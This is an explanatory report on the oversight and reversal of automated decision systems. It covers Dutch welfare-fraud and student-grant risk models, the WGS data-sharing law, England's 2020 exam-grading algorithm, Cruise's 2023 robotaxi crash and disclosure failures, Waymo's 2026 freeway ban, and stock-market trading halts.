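Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank residents on welfare by their supposed risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and reconstructed its scores. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) explains that people received worse scores if they had limited Dutch or seemed shy to their social worker. Residents could face an intrusive investigation and lose their benefits, but they could not find out whether the model had flagged them or why.

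The shyness input turned a social worker's impression into a number that looked objective. The language input was a fairly obvious stand-in for migration background. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the bias fell disproportionately on migrant mothers in deprived areas, and that examining the model's categories could have revealed it before the city used the model. Detecting the bias early seems possible for an input like language, but a list of categories does not show how heavily the model relied on each one.

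Van Schie and colleagues say that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023, after the Lighthouse investigation. *WIRED*, which published the investigation with Lighthouse, reported that the city had already paused the model in 2021 after outside criticism. If the earlier date is right, the press did not cause the city to stop using the model, though the coverage made restarting it much harder.

DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to choose whose living arrangements to check. The profile assigned more risk to vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but together its criteria selected students with a migration background far more often than others. Journalists revealed the pattern in June 2023, and the education minister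 suspended the profile that month. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. The profile was a short set of rules written by people, so this kind of bias does not require machine learning.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a system without these faults. From 2021 it developed Smart Check, which scored new applications for social assistance. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, an official public list, the model used 15 data points and was trained on past cases to identify applications that needed further investigation. An enforcement employee checked each flagged application. The city also analysed the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

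Early tests of Smart Check showed bias and the city revised the model, according to a project summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city then piloted the new version on live applications to see whether it served residents better than the existing process. Some bias remained, including against women. The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective and scrapped it in 2023.

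A model can pass a test on old data and still fail on new applicants because the applicants have changed. Smart Check's training data was also a problem, because it recorded which applications had needed investigation, and that partly depends on where officials chose to look.

Correcting the bias against one group can also move it to another. Suppose a model flags 100 applications, 60 of them from migrants, and the city adjusts it to flag only 50 from migrants. If the total stays at 100, the model now flags ten more people from other groups, some of whom will have done nothing wrong. The city therefore has to measure the effect on every group again after each correction.

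Amsterdam's decision is unusual among the Dutch cases because the city had planned a trial with a real possibility of stopping. The city also gave journalists, at their request, several versions of the algorithm and data from the pilot. The Hague court had no such access to SyRI.

### Did the 2025 data-sharing law bring SyRI back?

The Data Processing by Partnerships Act, known by its Dutch initials WGS, took effect on 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). They deal with complex care and safety cases, organised crime, the integrity of the financial sector, and hidden or criminal assets (the iCOV partnership).

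In *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet* (2020), Privacy First complained that the government was submitting the bill, a larger successor to SyRI, so soon after the SyRI ruling. The lower house passed the bill that December, but the Senate took another three and a half years to do so. Meanwhile, the Dutch Data Protection Authority repeatedly objected to the drafts. It wanted a judge to review data sharing in advance, according to *AP verwerpt opnieuw wet voor data-uitwisseling* (2023), a report in the Dutch IT publication Computable.

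The SyRI coalition made the critics' fullest case in *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), a letter urging senators to reject the bill. The coalition wrote that the partnerships could share suspicions and blacklists as well as facts, including with private companies. A single participant could block a person's request to see the data. Because partners could also coordinate their enforcement, the coalition feared they would in effect punish people without a criminal court. It compared this with the practices that preceded the childcare scandal.

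The government replied that the WGS was different in kind from SyRI. In a debate published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official record, a member of the lower house summarised the minister as saying that SyRI had linked large amounts of data using risk models that no one could test, and had not informed the people concerned. The member then asked whether the new law would require models to be testable and people to be informed. In later written answers, published in the same record, the minister listed safeguards that included independent privacy audits, compulsory staff training, committees to advise on lawfulness and extra protections for automated analysis.

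The government also narrowed the role of software. Of the four partnerships, only iCOV may carry out automated data analysis, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerp van een algemene maatregel* (2024), which contains advice from the Council of State (the government's legal adviser) and the justice minister's reply.

| | SyRI | WGS |
|---|---|---|
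| Main purpose | Finding benefit, tax and labour-law fraud | Fighting organised crime and money laundering, tracing assets, handling complex care and safety cases |
| Who supplies data | Public bodies | Public bodies and some private ones, including banks |
| Automated analysis | In every project | Only in iCOV |
| Advice on lawfulness | A steering group from interested agencies, whose advice was not binding | A committee of participants' own experts; managers must give reasons for departing from its advice |

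Accounts differ on whether people will be told when their data is shared. The SyRI coalition wrote that the partnerships would not notify them, while Computable later reported that people receive a notice once organisations exchange their data. If a participant blocked their request for access, people who received a notice would still not know what had been shared.

The lawfulness committees are the closest the WGS comes to the independent review that the Hague court found missing. They are stronger than SyRI's steering group, but their members still work for the organisations whose plans they assess. The Council of State therefore suggested an outside chair, but the minister declined to require one. He argued that suitable outsiders would be hard to find and could not see personal data, that committee members do not process the data themselves, and that independent data protection officers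 can check their advice. These practical points are reasonable, but his decision leaves no one outside the partnership with the power to refuse a project before it starts.

The WGS does not bring back the scoring of whole neighbourhoods for welfare fraud, so calling it a reinstatement of SyRI goes too far. It brings back automated analysis only for iCOV, which works on assets. The critics have a stronger case about data sharing, but the ruling had never fully stopped that. Senators noted that the four partnerships had already been exchanging data for years without a proper legal basis. In January 2024 iCOV's members wanted the military police to join without waiting for the law.

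That history divided the Senate when it passed the bill on 18 June 2024. Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) records the parties' reasons. The liberal party D66 voted in favour because the law gave existing practice a legal basis and added safeguards. Most of the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA group accepted that the law improved on existing practice but still thought its protections too weak. The Party for the Animals voted against because the minister could not rule out a second benefits scandal. The minister had promised a review after the law's first year, so the review was due from March 2026.

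## The British exam-grading algorithm of 2020

In the summer of 2020, a statistical model in England set the exam grades of almost a whole year group, whereas the Dutch models only selected people for officials to investigate. The government dropped the English model four days after students received their A-level results.

Pupils in England take exams called GCSEs at 16, and most university applicants take A-levels at 18. Universities make offers that depend on A-level grades. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary told Parliament that schools would close because of the coronavirus and that the summer's exams would not go ahead. Students would get calculated grades instead. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, explained how the calculation worked in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

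### Why Ofqual did not simply use teachers' grades

Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject, and for a ranking of the students within each grade. Research suggested that teachers overestimate about a third of grades, get half right and underestimate a sixth. They are better at ranking students. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. That is a sensible way to judge one student, but some of the class would have had a bad day in a real exam.

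Using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level entries getting the top grade, A*, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share getting B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. On 31 March the education secretary had directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years', as far as possible. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and, in most classes, discarded the teachers' grades.

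The exam boards ran the model, and its grades took effect without approval from a teacher or examiner, so it counts as acting alone on the five-position scale of automation. It covered about 718,000 A-level entries from 275,000 students. Small classes were the main exception.

### How the model worked

The model first predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in a subject, then decided which students got which grades. For A-levels, it started with the school's results over the previous three years. It then compared the GCSE results of the 2020 students with those of earlier students, using the national relationship between GCSE and A-level results. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1 percent of students in the top decile at GCSE went on to get an A*, compared with 0.5 percent of those in the fifth decile.

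For each grade, the calculation was:

predicted share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better. The shares predicted by the national pattern are p for those past students and q for this year's students. The match rate, r, is the share of students whose GCSE records the boards could find, either among past students or among this year's, whichever is lower. If r was zero, the prediction depended only on the school's past results.

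The boards then assigned grades down the teachers' ranking to match the predicted share of each grade. Finally, they adjusted grade boundaries nationally, which moved some borderline students up or down.

Suppose 20 students take history at a school where 60 took it over the previous three years, and none of the 60 got an A*. Based on the national pattern, 10 percent of the past students and 15 percent of this year's would get an A or better. With a match rate of 80 percent, the model adds 80 percent of that 5-point difference, or 4 points, to the school's past rate of 5 percent and predicts 9 percent. That is 1.8 students, so two get an A. The table repeats the calculation for every grade, using invented figures and leaving out the national adjustment.

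| Grade or better | Past students | Predicted this year | Number by teachers' grades | Number by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.8% | 1 | 0 |
| A | 5% | 9% | 4 | 2 |
| B | 20% | 24% | 9 | 5 |
| C | 60% | 64% | 16 | 13 |
| D | 85% | 89% | 19 | 18 |
| E | 95% | 95% | 20 | 19 |

The best student drops from A* to A, and the fourth-best from A to B. The lowest-ranked student, whose teachers expected an E, gets no grade because 5 percent of past students failed.

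Excellent GCSEs would hardly have helped the best student, because the model used GCSE results only to describe the class as a group. In Ofqual's example subject, a student in the top tenth by GCSE results counted as 0.361 of an A*. In a class of 20, that would add at most 1.8 percentage points to the predicted share of A* grades. The model gave no one in the class an A* unless the predicted share was at least 2.5 percent, or half a student.

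### Was it reasonable to use a school's record?

Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of correspondence released under freedom-of-information law, contains a warning, written before the results came out, that students would be judged on their school's past attainment "and not on individual merit". The same message includes a complaint that improving schools would lose out.

Ofqual had considered the second point. It found that only 0.8 percent of schools and colleges had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016, so a recent improvement was a poor guide to the next year. Ofqual (2020) announced before results day that the model would ignore such trends. Ignoring them was defensible as forecasting, but it did not help students at the few schools that really had improved.

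*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias named after a slogan from the protests, defends part of the approach. It argues that it was reasonable to adjust teachers' grades where a school's past grades and exam results had a stable relationship, but unfair to make individual students' grades follow the school's record in such detail. A gentler adjustment might have lowered every grade at a school whose teachers were usually generous, while still allowing an A* even if nobody there had got one before. However, Ofqual could not test an approach that relied more on teachers' grades, because it had no equivalent grades from earlier years.

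Ofqual tested its model on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding the smallest classes, the model's predictions were within one grade of the real result for more than 90 percent of students. But one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. The tests also assumed that teachers had ranked their students correctly, which nobody could check for 2020.

Ofqual also looked for bias against poorer students and ethnic minorities, and concluded that the process had introduced none. It acknowledged that it did not aim to reduce existing gaps between groups. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education, objects to this approach because a model that assigns grades from past results reproduces the inequality in those results, even if it passes a test of fairness between groups.

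### Why very small classes kept their teachers' grades

If three students take A-level music, each is a third of the class, so a prediction that 20 percent will get a particular grade doesn't correspond to a whole number of students. Nobody can tell from nine past results whether this year's three deserve As or Cs.

Ofqual measured class size as the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry for the earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. A class of 8 with 24 past students counted as 12. If the measure was above 15, only the model's prediction counted. Below 15, the teachers' grades counted for more as the class got smaller, and in the smallest classes they were used unchanged. A school with no past results in a subject also kept its teachers' grades.

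The rule was statistically sound, but it gave students in small classes an unfair advantage. Teachers' grades were generous on average, so a student in a class of four could keep a generous grade while a student in a class of 30 lost one. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their students were more likely to benefit.

### Four days in August

Scotland had its own exam system and standardisation process. It published results on 4 August, and after a week of protest its government restored the grades that teachers had estimated.

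England published A-level results two days later, on 13 August. Almost 40 percent of English students had results downgraded, according to the URL of a Guardian report from that day cited in *Beyond "Fairness"*. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 percent of grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but about 26,000 differed by two or more. Although the share of entries at A or above had risen by 2.4 percentage points since 2019, students noticed that their results were much worse than their teachers had expected.

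Students protested, and some threatened legal action with the help of campaign groups. Ofqual had offered an autumn exam to anyone unhappy with a grade, but this did little to help students whose university places depended on their August results. On 17 August the government and Ofqual withdrew the model's grades. The decision also covered GCSEs, whose results were due three days later.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) credits the protests with the reversal. Scotland's example must have helped too, since ministers in London would otherwise have had to explain why English students deserved worse treatment than Scottish ones. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, left on 25 August. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm" (*Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics*, 2023). The model had done roughly what his education secretary asked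 for in March, although Johnson's phrase suggests a malfunction.

### Correcting a whole year's grades at once

Ending a system does not change the decisions it has already made. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners of abandoned algorithms did not revisit past decisions, and they cite the A-level grades as a case where the owner did. A mass correction of this kind replaces all the affected decisions at once, without waiting for each person to appeal.

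Reversing automated decisions requires a list of the people affected and a substitute decision for each of them. Ofqual had both because schools had submitted teachers' grades in June. A reversal also needs a rule for people who benefited from the original error. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) states that each student in England received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

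Students kept any grade increase the algorithm had given them. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* is therefore not quite right to say that the algorithm had no impact on the grades students eventually received.

The rule also meant that final results could not be lower than the teachers' grades, so at least 13.9 percent of grades were A*. That is about 45,000 more A* grades than the 2019 share would have produced. Ofqual had warned that such an increase would be far larger than any it had seen in a single year.

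Ofqual had also explained that using teachers' grades would be unfair because schools had no common standard for them. Suppose two students would both have got a B in the exam, but one has a strict teacher who puts down a B and the other has a generous teacher who puts down an A. The first student ends up a grade lower because their teacher was accurate. Students from 2019 and 2021 might also have to compete for jobs and courses against 2020 students with inflated grades.

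These harms were real but harder to see. A student whose grade fell from A to C knew on results day, while the student with the strict teacher could not find out what a different school would have given. The correction also couldn't make up for the four days universities had spent filling places using the old grades.

When the pandemic stopped exams again in 2021, England used teachers' grades without a standardising model, and ordinary exams returned in 2022. Exam boards still use national predictions as a guide when setting grade boundaries, but in a normal year senior examiners look at students' work before recommending where the boundaries should go.

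### Why the reversal was so quick

England's grading algorithm was withdrawn far sooner than the systems in Australia and Michigan, partly because A-level students across the country got their grades on the same morning. They could compare results with classmates by lunchtime, and that evening the news reported a pattern that might have taken a lawyer years to piece together. In Australia and Michigan, people learned of their debts one at a time and often did not know that software was responsible.

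They also knew that a statistical model was to blame. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) had told schools that the model would standardise the grades and pointed them to a film and factsheet about it, although Ofqual held back the precise details until results day. University applicants could also compare the model's grades with those their teachers had already predicted.

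The reversal was probably possible within days because Ofqual had already collected grades from schools along with the rankings. If it had collected only rankings, it would have had to ask thousands of schools for grades in the middle of the summer holidays. The reversal also cost the government little money directly, since it owed nobody a refund.

### What stayed behind in Bangladesh

British exam boards also award A-levels abroad. For *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Ehsan, Singh and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh. As in Britain, the boards there used teachers' grades, a ranking and a statistical adjustment based partly on a school's past results. Students in Bangladesh got their grades on 11 August. On 17 August Cambridge, one of the two boards, withdrew the adjusted grades worldwide and promised that no student would get a lower grade than the teacher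 had given. All 33 students' grades rose or stayed the same.

Ehsan and colleagues argue that the reversal did not remove the algorithm's influence, and they call what remained an "algorithmic imprint". The model required a strict ranking of students, so the boards had forbidden ties, and teachers had to separate students they considered equal. All the teachers interviewed for the study said they would have graded differently without the ranking. Nobody graded the students again after the reversal, so the final grades were the ones teachers had prepared for the model.

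Dropping the model did not fix other weaknesses in the grades. Many students in Bangladesh do most of their studying in the last month or two before an exam, and few of the schools had kept careful records of earlier work because it had never counted. Some schools set students years of past papers to fill the gap, and many students copied the published answers. Teachers also tend to mark practice exams harshly to make students work harder. Several had assumed that the algorithm would correct for this by raising the grades. If a teacher had kept a grade low for that reason, the reversal made it final.

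Relationships between students and teachers also suffered. Students could not reach the exam boards, so they blamed their teachers, one of whom had 83 missed calls within two hours on results day. Many students later apologised.

The interviews began almost a year after the events. In the second round, the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint before asking people to reflect on it, which may have encouraged them to find one. The study also can't show how many grades would have been different without the ranking. But the main claim does not depend on anyone's memory. In England, too, teachers had ranked their students for a model, and the replacement grades were the ones teachers had submitted in June.

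## Cruise's driverless taxis in California

In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a San Francisco company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the street. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told it about the dragging. When a driverless taxi injures someone, the best evidence is usually video and sensor data held by the company that runs it, whereas students in England could see on results day how Ofqual's model had affected their grades.

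### Who allowed the cars to drive alone

A driverless taxi tracks the objects around it, predicts where they will go, and sets its own speed and path. Cruise's cars also determined whether they had hit something and decided what to do next. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car in the October crash had no driver and no remote supervisor watching continuously. Contractors in Arizona could connect to it when something went wrong, but on the five-position scale of automation, the car counts as acting alone.

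Cruise needed permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public (deployment). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge for rides. Cruise started driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging in June 2022. In August 2023 the CPUC gave further approval to Cruise and Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

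By then the city was in dispute with Cruise, whose cars had blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. A week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the taxi's passenger, and the DMV asked the company to scale back. The request was a clear official warning about the cars, but it did not concern what a car does after hitting a person.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

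Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports that January, after redacting parts of Exponent's.

At 9:29 pm the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then started crossing there against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

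| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 before | The software sends a command to brake |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 after | It starts moving again |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

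The car moved again because its software misidentified where the car had hit her. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact like this one, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a less serious side impact. The software located an impact by looking up the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidars (laser sensors) could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and made the car pull over.

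Even then the car should not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. Exponent called the misjudged impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. It found no sensor or other hardware failure.

The car stopped for the second time only because the trapped woman's body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. The software never recognised that someone was underneath. Without the wheel spin, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

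Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Koopman objects that this car set off again after a twentieth of a second, before the contractors in Arizona could assess the situation. They connected within five seconds, when it was already moving. He argues that it should have needed their permission. This would move one decision from "alone" to "approval" and leave the rest of the driving as it was. It would also leave more taxis standing in the road after harmless bumps, which San Francisco had already complained about.

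It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver probably could not have, and that the car might not have been able to either. However, by Exponent's own figures, the car would not have touched her if it had braked 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane. That left no time to react to her landing, but the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, in view of the car's cameras. Exponent assumed people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and a computer should be faster. Koopman adds that the car had accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

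### What Cruise did not tell regulators

Early news reports blamed Cruise for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 am an engineer messaged colleagues that the car had dragged the woman, and more than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed regulators later that morning.

Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions. According to Quinn Emanuel, a poor internet connection made the video freeze or go blank in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The California DMV (2023), however, wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so its account of the meetings is one-sided.

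That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. One of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it was. The DMV later learned of the movement from another agency and asked for the full video on 10 October. Cruise first showed officials a different edit without the clearest camera angles, then provided the full video on 13 October. At a meeting on 16 October, an official accused the company of misleading the department.

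Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive them. Its best evidence is that Cruise sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, within hours of briefing the agency. But Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. For the federal reports at least, that admission makes it harder to accept Quinn Emanuel's view that Cruise made only mistakes of judgment.

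### Why the DMV suspended the permits

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The company could still test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV set no end date but listed what Cruise had to do before the agency would consider restoring the permits.

The DMV's two main stated reasons for the suspension were that the cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian and that Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement had made their safety harder to judge. Either reason could have justified it, but the timing suggests that lost trust mattered a great deal. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted, and in that time its officials came to believe that Cruise had misled them. A political consultant working for Cruise also relayed a second-hand account from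 the governor's office that the DMV was angry about the video.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". That may be fair to the DMV, but the firm was not asked to assess whether the cars were safe. Koopman argues that they had serious technical faults, regardless of what the company told regulators.

A regulator that doubts a company's honesty also has trouble deciding when to let it restart. The DMV relied on Cruise for the video, the data and the tests of any repair. It therefore required Cruise, as one condition of restarting, to explain why it had not shared complete data at the start. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash, whereas Cruise lost its permits after the injury of one pedestrian, whom another driver had hit first.

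### Cruise stops everywhere

The DMV's order applied only in California, but Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that by 27 October Cruise had stopped driverless operations across the country to "earn public trust". The company told NHTSA that no new incident had prompted the decision and that it would keep running cars with a person supervising. Cruise was also under federal pressure, as NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October.

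On 2 November, a month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. For software, a recall means reporting the defect to NHTSA and correcting it. Cruise's update would have kept the car still after it hit the woman, but fixing this immediate fault did not restore the company's permits.

Cruise changed its leadership and staffing as well as its software. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

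The official penalties were small. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine over the false report, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but put off pursuing it while the company keeps to agreed terms. Cruise also offered to pay $75,000 over its dealings with the CPUC, where the possible fine was $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). Its reported settlement with the injured woman was larger, at $8 million to $12 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

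### GM ends the funding

According to Mathews (2024), GM's executives kept saying for more than a year that Cruise's robotaxis would soon be back. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis, which made the suspension permanent. It moved Cruise's work into driver assistance, including systems like Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, according to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

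GM attributed its exit from the robotaxi business to the time and money needed to expand it and to an increasingly competitive market. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), so the fines can hardly have mattered. The crash and the lost trust probably contributed indirectly, because Cruise spent the following year trying to get back on the road while its rival Waymo grew. Waymo had announced an expansion to Miami the week before GM's decision. But running robotaxis would have been expensive even if Cruise had kept its permits, and GM might have given up anyway.

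### Waymo's expansion and its own recalls

The DMV took away Cruise's authority to run driverless cars but not Waymo's. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 13 areas of the United States, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It allowed its cars on freeways in five of them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In June 2026 it had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). That is about four times the number Cruise recalled in 2023. Recall counts only roughly indicate how much the cars drive, but Waymo alone had clearly grown well beyond Cruise's former size.

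Waymo issued the June recall because its cars had driven past closed ramps into freeway construction sites. It paused freeway rides and resumed them that summer. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area in the Bay Area in early November. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety and barred them from California's freeways from 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide.

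| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the DMV stopped | All driverless driving in California | Driverless driving on California's freeways |
| Main reasons | Dragging a pedestrian and not disclosing it | Repeatedly entering construction zones |
| Time from the latest incident cited | 22 days | 5 days |
| What the company stopped elsewhere | All driverless driving | Freeway rides |
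| What could continue in California | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless rides on city streets, and freeway testing with a specialist at the wheel |

Waymo then filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over junctions where a person directs traffic. It had already updated its software for the junction problem after a collision involving an officer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. On 21 November it was still working on the freeway problem, and freeway rides remained suspended. Waymo had evidently returned to freeways too early in the summer. This time it has to convince the DMV that its fixes work before it can resume in California.

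Cruise lost its authority to run cars without drivers after the crash, but Waymo extended its driverless service to more cars and cities, so the authority given to driverless cars did not shrink overall. When Waymo paused its freeway trips, its city service kept running.

### Smaller restrictions than a suspension

In August 2023 the DMV asked Cruise to scale back. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can now order limits on a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The freeway ban is a limit of this kind. Since 1 July police have also been able to issue notices when driverless cars break traffic laws. Repeated or severe violations can lead to increasingly tough action, up to the loss of a permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles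 will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

Within two minutes of an emergency message, a company must also direct its cars to leave the area and stay away, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The same rules allow driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, so California opened its roads to driverless freight trucks while making partial restrictions easier to impose.

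A regulator can impose a partial restriction sooner than a full ban because it does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local television station that driverless cars remain safer than human drivers but often misunderstand context. If he is right about their safety, taking them off every street because of a freeway problem would move some passengers into more dangerous cars with human drivers. A freeway ban can still put strong pressure on a company. Koopman told the *New York Times* that Waymo needs freeways for airport trips, which he considers a huge part of the business it could win.

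Such limits would have worked less well for Cruise. Its software could misjudge an impact on any street and in any weather, so a smaller fleet would have made it less likely that a car would drag another pedestrian, but would not have made any single car safer. Requiring remote approval before a car moved after a collision would have addressed the fault more directly. But the DMV would still have depended on Cruise to report whether its cars were waiting for approval.

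## Automatic halts in stock-market trading

A stock exchange has the price of every trade as it happens, so it can decide in advance how large a price movement will stop trading and have a computer apply the rule. California's regulators, by contrast, needed Cruise's video before they could judge what its car had done. In the United States, trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly, under written rules that set the conditions for both stopping and restarting. This happened 37 times on a typical day in 2025.

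### How software came to place orders alone

An investor who wants to sell a million shares seldom offers them all at once, because buyers would see the offer and lower their bids. Brokers use software that splits a large "parent" order into small "child" orders. The software chooses the size and timing of each child order and sends it wherever it finds buyers, too fast for anyone to approve it. This puts the software at the "acts alone" position on the five-position scale of automation, although the parent order should limit how much it can trade.

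In October 2006 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) introduced a mix of automatic and manual trading, according to *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a staff paper from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. If a stock's price moved past a set limit, the NYSE temporarily replaced automatic trading in it with a manual auction. This gave the decision back to people, which the later halts do not do. Other exchanges kept trading the stock, so its price could differ between exchanges. The NYSE dropped the arrangement in January 2015.

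After the crash of 1987, exchanges adopted rules for halting the whole market. In 2010, the lowest threshold for a halt was a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe. The fund manager Waddell & Reed then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the report of a joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

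Trading volume doesn't reliably show how many people want to buy. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If high-speed trading firms buy those contracts and quickly resell them to one another, volume might double to 40,000. The algorithm then sells 3,600, even though no additional buyers have agreed to hold them.

By 2:40 pm the S&P 500 was down 4.35 percent, and within seven minutes it was down 8.58 percent, according to slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that month. The Dow fell 9.16 percent, just short of the lowest threshold for a market-wide halt. The rebound began when the futures exchange's own safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

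No such pause applied to individual shares across all exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel those trades. They chose the 60 percent threshold after the event, and it produced odd results. Someone who had sold a $50 share for $20 got it back, but if the price had been $21, the sale stood and the seller lost $29.

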